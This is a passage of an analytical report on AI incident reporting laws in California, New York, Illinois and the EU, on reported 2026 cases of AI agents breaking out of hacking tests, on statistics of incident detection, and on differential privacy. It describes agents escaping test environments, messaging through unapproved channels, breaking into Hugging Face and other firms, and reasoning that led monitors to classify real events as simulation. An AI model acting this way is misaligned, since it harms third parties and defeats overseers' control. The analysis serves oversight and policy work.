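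## What the law requires developers to report

A law can make a developer disclose an incident that no journalist has heard about. Without one, companies choose when and whom to tell. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

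California and the European Union already require some reports, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. All four set reporting thresholds high enough that a company could have an alarming incident without having to report it to anyone.

### Four laws compared

The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then replaced the original text of New York's RAISE Act with text that closely follows California's law. Illinois's governor signed a similar act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois deadline and recipients in the table match the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), a summary of the signed law. The other Illinois details follow the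 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as the state Senate passed it.

The EU's AI Act places its reporting duty on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the most powerful models. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of these deadlines, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives the maximum fine.

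| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
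| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | As in California | As in California | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code's deadlines include 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | No separate rule in the sources used here |
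| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| What becomes public | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | The Commission has told journalists whether OpenAI filed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of global turnover |

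Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face the American penalties, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

An event is a critical safety incident in the three states if it fits one of these descriptions:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.
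- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Under the first description, a developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. California's act is inconsistent on this point, because its section on whistleblowers also counts weight thefts that only damage property.

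The European definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is wider in some respects. It covers an AI malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One patient's death from a chatbot's bad medical advice could meet this definition. In the American states, the same death would count only if it resulted from "loss of control", which the acts don't define. DLA Piper notes that many of the European terms are vague or undefined too.

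The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company might argue that it had not discovered the incident until its investigation was complete. In Australia, OpenAI finished its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings, and later apologised for waiting. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

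A report in California has to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Under the European code, a report also covers the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response and a root cause analysis, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An official could use these details to question the developer's explanation, which a Californian report might not include at all.

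### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, California held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

That is unsurprising given the definition. The attack was a cyberattack by AI agents, but it fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it injured nobody. Only the clause on deception might have applied, and a developer could dispute both whether its agents had deceived it and whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have led to a report either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no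 breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it led to none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that this breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

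A later incident might escape the reporting requirements for several reasons, one of which is that it caused no harm. OpenAI filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, although they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. As The Next Web points out, there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model's misbehaviour when it has no concrete consequences. A company might be within its rights to stay silent about such an event, even if the same behaviour could do serious damage the next time.

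The duty to report may also not cover unreleased models, because it applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test is unclear. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the act. If they do not, a developer could avoid the duty by keeping its most dangerous models in-house, where outsiders are least likely to notice what they do.

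In practice, the company is the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Commission can now demand documents and access to models, and by late November it was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These powers help Europe investigate the incidents it hears about, but it still needs a way to learn about the others.

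### The White House's demand

The US federal government began to address developer reporting in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic's accidental visa applications prompted the first "action" of the White House's new AI task force. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

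The demand probably has little legal force of its own. A task force can't normally create a legal duty by announcing one, and Fischer and Presta wrote roughly seven weeks later that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had already signed a White House accord in September that committed them to controls and audits.

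State law could make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable against developers that choose to follow it. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document instead, and breaking it becomes a violation of California's act. New York has a similar rule but would require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports. California has no such requirement, so its officials might see fewer reports.

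### What GovAI would change

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations, and most of them address gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed:

1. Mandatory reporting should include near misses. At present, the American laws reach an event without casualties or huge damage only through the clause on deception.
2. It should include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would matter most in the EU, because the American laws already cover internal use when the harm is severe enough.
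3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU doesn't require this now.
4. Governments should require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
5. The rules should specify what data developers must preserve. California makes developers keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but has no such rule for the logs of an incident.
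6. Governments should pilot safe harbour arrangements that encourage candid, early reports.
7. Developers should have to plan how they will fix failures. Someone should check that they carry out the plan, and the lessons should reach the rest of the industry.

GovAI argues that existing regimes have important gaps because the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies they breached and government evaluators. This evidence is weaker than it looks because reports to California are confidential, so the public wouldn't have learned about an incident from one even if the system had worked. Snow's statement that the breach fell below the threshold is much stronger evidence of a gap.

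Requiring developers to report near misses as well would add to the regulator's workload. The Frontier Model Forum warns that poorly designed reporting schemes can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. If ten developers each reported one near miss a day, the AI Office would get 3,650 reports a year. The unit that polices frontier developers had 36 people in August, so each would have about 100 reports a year to read on top of their other work. A regulator could reduce the load by asking for a short record of every near miss and a full report only on those that could have caused severe harm. It would then rely on developers to classify near misses honestly, although auditors could check a sample against the logs.

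### Smaller developers and open models

A developer that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must still report in all three American states. However, the penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces little consequence for failing to report. A company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has no duty to report. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but it doesn't extend this to companies that have only smaller models.

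Open models create a reporting gap that a lower threshold wouldn't close. Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights, and a small firm downloads them, removes the safeguards and runs agents that attack a hospital. The small firm used little computing power, so it isn't a frontier developer under California's act. The original developer must report critical incidents involving its models, but only after discovering them. It can't see what people do with copies on their own machines, so it might learn about the attack from the news.

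Europe has a similar gap. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) explains that companies whose general-purpose models lack systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor and report, and don't have to exchange information about serious incidents with the businesses that build products on their models. Separate rules require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the organisations that use them, to report on those systems, so the authorities may still learn of a harmful incident if the product falls into that category.

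The case for wider reporting is that a model of any size can harm people. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) note that general-purpose AI is causing more real-world harm as its use spreads. They treat the policy goal and the choice of who submits reports as separate design decisions. A government that wants early warning of catastrophes might reasonably start with a few frontier developers, while one that wants to know how often chatbots give dangerous advice would need reports from hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses.

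The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but it acknowledged in the act that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which was the obstacle in the Hugging Face case.

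### Whether a report should count against the company that files it

The main objection to mandatory reporting is that a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If the company's lawyers expect that, they will remove everything that engineers elsewhere could learn from. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, thinks efforts to collect safety data have probably reached an impasse, and that companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better.

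The state laws protect reports from public records requests, but they contain no clause that prevents a prosecutor or a plaintiff from using a report against the company. An incident isn't a violation of the acts, but a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework, and an honest account of an incident might reveal that failure. Illinois sends reports directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over violations. By contrast, American aviation regulators had NASA collect pilots' reports instead of collecting them themselves.

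Some of the fear may be excessive. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, so there may be no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. But a report could supply that proof, for example by showing that staff knew about an agent's behaviour and let it continue.

Fines can outweigh this fear only if they are large enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that an incident would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits once the facts came out. If the company reports the incident, it pays $20 million. If it conceals the incident, it pays $20 million plus a fine if it is caught, and nothing if it isn't. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, concealment is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 95%. Under the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined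 $300 million, and reporting would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed about 6%. A cover-up would also damage the company's reputation, but the American fines look too small to change many decisions by themselves.

A safe harbour would instead make reporting cheaper. If it cut a reporting company's lawsuit costs from $20 million to $5 million, California's small fine would be enough to make reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 24%. The drawback is that some of the $15 million saved might otherwise have gone to people the incident harmed.

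How much victims lose under a safe harbour depends on what it protects. If it only stops others from using the report itself, a plaintiff could still demand the underlying logs and emails and question the staff. If it also protects the facts, a company could escape responsibility for a serious failure by reporting it promptly. The narrower version seems better for a pilot, with no protection for deliberate wrongdoing or for reports that leave out known facts. But it would reassure companies less, since a good lawyer might reconstruct most of the report from the logs.

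The public also has an interest in seeing the reports. California justified keeping them secret on the grounds that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack while other companies are still exposed to it, but a weaker reason to permanently withhold the fact that a named company had an incident and what it did about it. The state's yearly summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so readers won't be able to use it to compare developers. A summary with no incidents would mean only that the office had reviewed none that met a very high threshold.

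Delayed publication could serve both interests. A company would report in confidence within days, and a version that names the company but omits dangerous technical details would be published after the problem is fixed. The company would still face bad press, but the public could judge how it responded. New York could try something like this without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident.

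## What incident records can show

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The law probably did not require most of these admissions, so they are a fair test of what outsiders learn when companies largely decide what to share.

### How the 2026 cases came to light

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face noticed first and announced the break-in on 16 July, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, after a security alert about its own systems. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its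 role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report described the earlier events. In late May an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and agents getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. A single "date of discovery" would not show that people at OpenAI had seen the behaviour nearly eight weeks before the company understood how serious it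 was.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three intrusions, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January, in runs that the first search had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

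Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of candour than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, so OpenAI's part might have come out anyway. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. But it didn't name the victims, and it left some questions open. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone noticed odd activity before 23 July, and asked again who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

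All four intrusions happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that also tests other developers' models. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. The public learned about the breaches in stages. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the incident to a mistake by its testing partner.

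Google's models broke into three companies' systems in May. Google heard about this at the end of July but thought it did not need to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). It confirmed the intrusions in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* learned of them. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information.

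On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious events, including the visa applications and the false murder tip. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026), it withheld the names of the organisations involved, at the request of some of them. Two of the names are public because the Philadelphia police and the State Department disclosed their own involvement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the State Department's dates, and *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the dates for the tip.

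| Case (all 2026) | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | By September | September |
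| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

A police department received a false tip, which its safeguards flagged as spam. The department learned that an AI model had written the tip only when Anthropic contacted it, after 81 days. A strict reporting deadline could have eliminated at most the last nine days of that wait.

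### Working back from reports to events

Three numbers determine how many incidents appear in a public record:

reports = events × chance of detection × chance of reporting

If a company has 40 events, detects half of them and reports half of those it detects, it reports ten. A company that has only ten events, and detects and reports all of them, ends up with the same record. Readers can't work out the number of events, the detection rate and the reporting rate from the number of reports alone, so they need separate evidence about detection and reporting.

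In the 2026 cases, Anthropic's first search found three of the four intrusions it now knows about, although it had all the transcripts and knew what it was looking for. Its routine checks had found fewer. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until that search, months after the first intrusion.

Some events are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the transcripts of the intrusions. The monitors would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the events as a simulation. If this is typical, some of the events that matter most may be the least likely to be detected.

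The developer of an open model may have almost no chance of detecting an incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers can't easily observe what happens to models that other people run. Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy the models. They also want reporting to cost less, because New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

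Developers also differ in how likely they are to report an incident. One company told four developers about the same testing fault at about the same time. Anthropic published within days, while Google said nothing for seven weeks. A comparison of their public records in August would have reflected disclosure policies more than safety.

Companies also know about far more events than they publish. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The handful of published cases is therefore a selection, made mostly by the companies. The figure doesn't prove that anyone was hiding tens of thousands of break-ins, since an investigation may find that an alert was trivial or false.

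### Why silence is not safety

Until mid-September, Google was one of the few leading developers with no disclosed security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google knew about the intrusions for the last seven weeks of that period. Before then, it had not disclosed them because nobody had told it about them.

A clean record is still some evidence that a company has had few incidents, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to have had four incidents or none. If each incident has a 25% chance of being both detected and reported, all four stay out of the record with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A company with no incidents always has a clean record. Seeing a clean record should therefore lower the reader's probability of four incidents from 50% to about 24%. If each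 incident has only a 20% chance of being detected, and each detected incident has a 20% chance of being reported, an incident becomes public 4% of the time, and a clean record lowers the probability only to about 46%.

Even the 24% is too optimistic if the company sets a single policy on whether to publish incidents. Suppose it detects half of its incidents and is equally likely to publish all of those or none. A company with four incidents would then have a clean record 53% of the time, and the reader's estimate should fall only to 35%. Google's belief that it didn't need to disclose its intrusions looks more like a policy of this kind than three separate decisions.

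### Why a rise may be good news

These cases began in January, but none was published until July 2026, so a chart by publication date would show a sudden outbreak that month. The increase in July came largely from people looking for incidents: Hugging Face published its break-in, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Anthropic searched its records in response to OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular alerted its clients. This is also the best evidence so far that incident sharing works, since OpenAI's report led Anthropic to find break-ins that it had missed for months.

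Plotting by the date of the event instead makes recent months seem to have too few incidents, because some haven't been found yet. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion. An event from November 2026 that takes as long to find won't show up until about June 2027.

Better detection can make the number of reported incidents rise even when fewer incidents occur. Suppose an industry has 20 incidents in one year and each has a 20% chance of reaching the public record. We would expect four reports. If the industry has ten incidents the next year, but better monitoring and stricter rules raise the chance to 80%, we would expect eight.

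Customers and regulators who hold a high incident count against a company give it a reason to stop looking for incidents. Anthropic has disclosed more kinds of incident than Google, but it also searched 481 million transcripts for them. Its higher count is weak evidence that its models behave worse and no evidence that they behave better.

### Incidents per what?

Aviation authorities can compare accidents with the number of flights. AI incident counts seldom come with a similar measure of usage, and the use of AI agents is growing fast. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September, quickly passed four million users. If incidents double from 10 to 20 while agent runs grow from one million to five million, the rate falls from 10 per million runs to 4.

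An incident rate depends heavily on which measure of use it is divided by. Anthropic's first three intrusions involved six test runs out of the 141,006 it searched, or about one in 23,500. All four intrusions involved seven runs out of roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts in which the model had no reason to attack anything, not because Anthropic's models became safer between the two searches. To learn how a model behaves when a hacking test is connected to the internet by mistake, a reader would need the number of hacking tests that had a live connection.

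The counts also depend on what a company treats as one incident. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, which Anthropic counted as one incident. OpenAI's report on "the Hugging Face incident" covers the July break-in, attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the takeover of an internal server in June. Another company might have listed these as three or four incidents.

A company with no recorded incidents also needs to measure how much its system is used. If it records no incidents in a million runs, the rule of three used for clean red team results gives an upper bound of about three incidents per million runs, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the company would have detected and published any incident. If each incident had only a 25% chance of becoming public, the bound would be four times as high, at about 12 per million.

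### What the press passes on

Public databases that rely on news reports also miss events that don't interest a journalist. In most of the 2026 cases, journalists reported the event only after a victim, a testing company or the developer had found it and someone had disclosed it. The exception is *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on Google, which revealed something the company had kept to itself.

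Journalists favour events that fit a story already in the headlines. ABC7 San Francisco presented Meta's case as the third of its kind, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A year earlier, a short statement about a flaw in an unnamed service would probably have attracted much less attention. Famous companies and dramatic break-ins also make better stories than the slow decline of a hospital's scheduling tool, so a database built from news will tend to overstate their share of incidents.

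A press-based collection can also include events in which no AI system did anything wrong. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns. The OECD's monitor classified this as a hazard because nobody had yet suffered harm but the models might be misused (OECD, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns*, 2026). That classification is defensible under the OECD's definitions, but the monitor had an entry for the government order within days, when no journalist could have written about the real intrusions from January, April and May.

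Early stories may also get details wrong. On 29 July Fortune (2026) was still waiting for key dates in the Hugging Face case. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several changes to Hugging Face's own account. Its first notice, on 16 July, reported access to limited internal data. A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July, later edits corrected the attack's reported duration, and on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its description of other organisations' roles. An editor who made a database entry in the first week would have had to keep updating it.

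### Estimating the events that nobody listed

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many events are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If 30% of the next catch have marks, the biologist infers that the first catch was about 30% of the fish in the lake.

For AI incidents, suppose one list has 30 events and another has 20, and that six events are on both. The first list therefore contains six of the second list's 20 events, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all events, the first list contains about 30% of those too, and 30 is 30% of 100. The general formula is:

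estimated events = (size of list A × size of list B) / events on both lists

The two lists contain 44 different events, so an estimated total of 100 would leave about 56 missing from both. The estimate is rough because the lists share so few events. With five shared events, the estimated total would be 120, and with seven it would be 86. A common correction for small samples gives a total of 92, with a 95% range of about 46 to 138.

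The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other, and this assumption can cause a larger error. Dramatic events are much more likely than quiet ones to reach any list. Suppose there were 325 events, of which 25 were dramatic. List A has 15 of the dramatic events and 15 of the 300 quiet ones, and list B has ten of each. If the selection within each group is random, the lists should share about six dramatic events and at most one quiet one. An analyst would again see lists of 30 and 20 events with six in common, estimate 100 events, and miss more than two thirds of the real total. The estimate also leaves out events that can't reach either list, such as escapes that a company never notices.

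For AI incidents, the formula usually underestimates the total because most public lists depend on the same news stories. MIT's tracker is an extreme case, since it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Every MIT entry would match, so the formula would return the exact size of the AI Incident Database, as though that database were complete.

Anonymity, by contrast, pushes the estimate up, because an analyst may not realise that two entries describe the same event if neither list names the company. Missing three of the six matches would double the estimate to 200. Anthropic's practice of not naming victims and California's use of anonymised summaries therefore make it harder to measure how many incidents are missing from the record. An auditor who could see the names in confidence could match the entries and publish only the total.

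Anthropic's two main searches are a small real example. The first found three intrusions, and the wider one found those three and the one from January. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3, or four intrusions, which suggests that Anthropic has found them all. But the searches were far from independent. The same company ran both, both depended on AI models to read the transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about all four intrusions when it designed the wider search. If Claude missed an intrusion in the first search, it could easily have missed it again in the second. An outside list, such as the victims' security logs, would be a much better check.

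### What one full report proves

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach shows that AI agents can get out of a test environment, work together without permission and break into another company. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, and the evidence for this one comes from several organizations. Hugging Face recorded the attack from its own side, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of how the models behaved.

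The report also shows that OpenAI admitted to this event and that its own monitoring eventually led it to the agents. Admitting to an incident is separate from detecting it. Google also admitted to its intrusions, but it learned of them from Irregular.

A full report can also help explain why an incident happened. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking test. These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so tasks that seemed impossible probably contributed to the agents' unauthorised behaviour. Other developers can look for such tasks in their own tests. Hoefer expects a larger body of reports to show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. That is likely, but any pattern will hold only for the kinds of event that companies notice and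 report.

One report can't establish how often such events happen, or that the company has disclosed all of them. In July Anthropic correctly reported that it had found three intrusions, but there was a fourth. It also changed its explanation. At first it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had misread evidence in a way that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed.

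A company that misunderstands a cause may fix the wrong thing, and even a sensible fix may not last. On 5 and 6 July, after its agents took over an internal server, OpenAI cut off their access and blocked the weaknesses they had used. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its progress by recreating one of its incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

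## Differential privacy and what a trained model reveals

If a chatbot shows a stranger part of someone's private email, the person who wrote it will probably never find out. Reported leaks are therefore poor evidence of whether a developer protects the people in its training data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks in advance, whether or not anyone notices them.

### What models remember

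A language model trained to predict text can memorise some passages almost word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had to be jailbroken first.

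These are close to worst cases. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. Websites also quote famous books repeatedly, whereas a private email may appear in the training data only once. The experiment shows that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to stop it from reproducing memorised text, but it does not show that these models would reproduce a particular person's email.

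An attacker may be able to learn private information without extracting any of the training text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, someone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

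Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. They measured how often the attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random text left out of training, so guessing would get 50%. The attack stayed below 70% on models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data. Repetition made the attack stronger, and the figure rose from 62% to 74% when a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

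Some earlier studies reported about 80% on large models, but they compared texts from before and after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could do well just by recognising newer text. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still describes membership as hard to detect in large language models because texts inside and outside the training data are so similar. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so a developer that has tested for only one of these dangers has little evidence about the other.

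### Epsilon, delta and the coin-flip survey

A computation is differentially private if its result would be about as likely with or without any one person's data. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the formal definition. They wrote this draft for NIST, which published the final version as Special Publication 800-226 in March 2025. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised computation M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

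Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

In the coin-flip survey from the 2020 report on verifiable claims, about half the answers are truthful and half are random. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes three quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes one quarter of the time. The first probability is three times the second, and the ratio is the same for "no" responses, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

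This ratio is a likelihood ratio, like the ones that measure the strength of a red team result. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that your true answer is yes. Hearing you say yes should raise their estimate to 25%. If the survey used enough noise to bring ε down to 0.1, the estimate could rise to only about 11%.

The protection weakens each time the data is used. If the researcher asks the same question again and you flip new coins, two yeses have a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises ε to about 2.2. After ten rounds the ratio could be as high as 59,049. The ε values of separate computations add up, so organisations often treat ε as a budget and count every use of the data against it.

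Many guarantees also include a second number, δ, which allows for rare failures:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose the survey software has a bug that publishes each person's true answer with probability one in a thousand. No value of ε allows this, because a leaked yes could not come from someone whose true answer is no. A δ of 0.001 does allow it, but a survey of 1,000 people would then expose one person on average. Near and Darais point out that a program could publish one randomly chosen person's complete record and still satisfy the definition if δ is a little above one divided by the number of people. Developers should therefore set δ far below that fraction.

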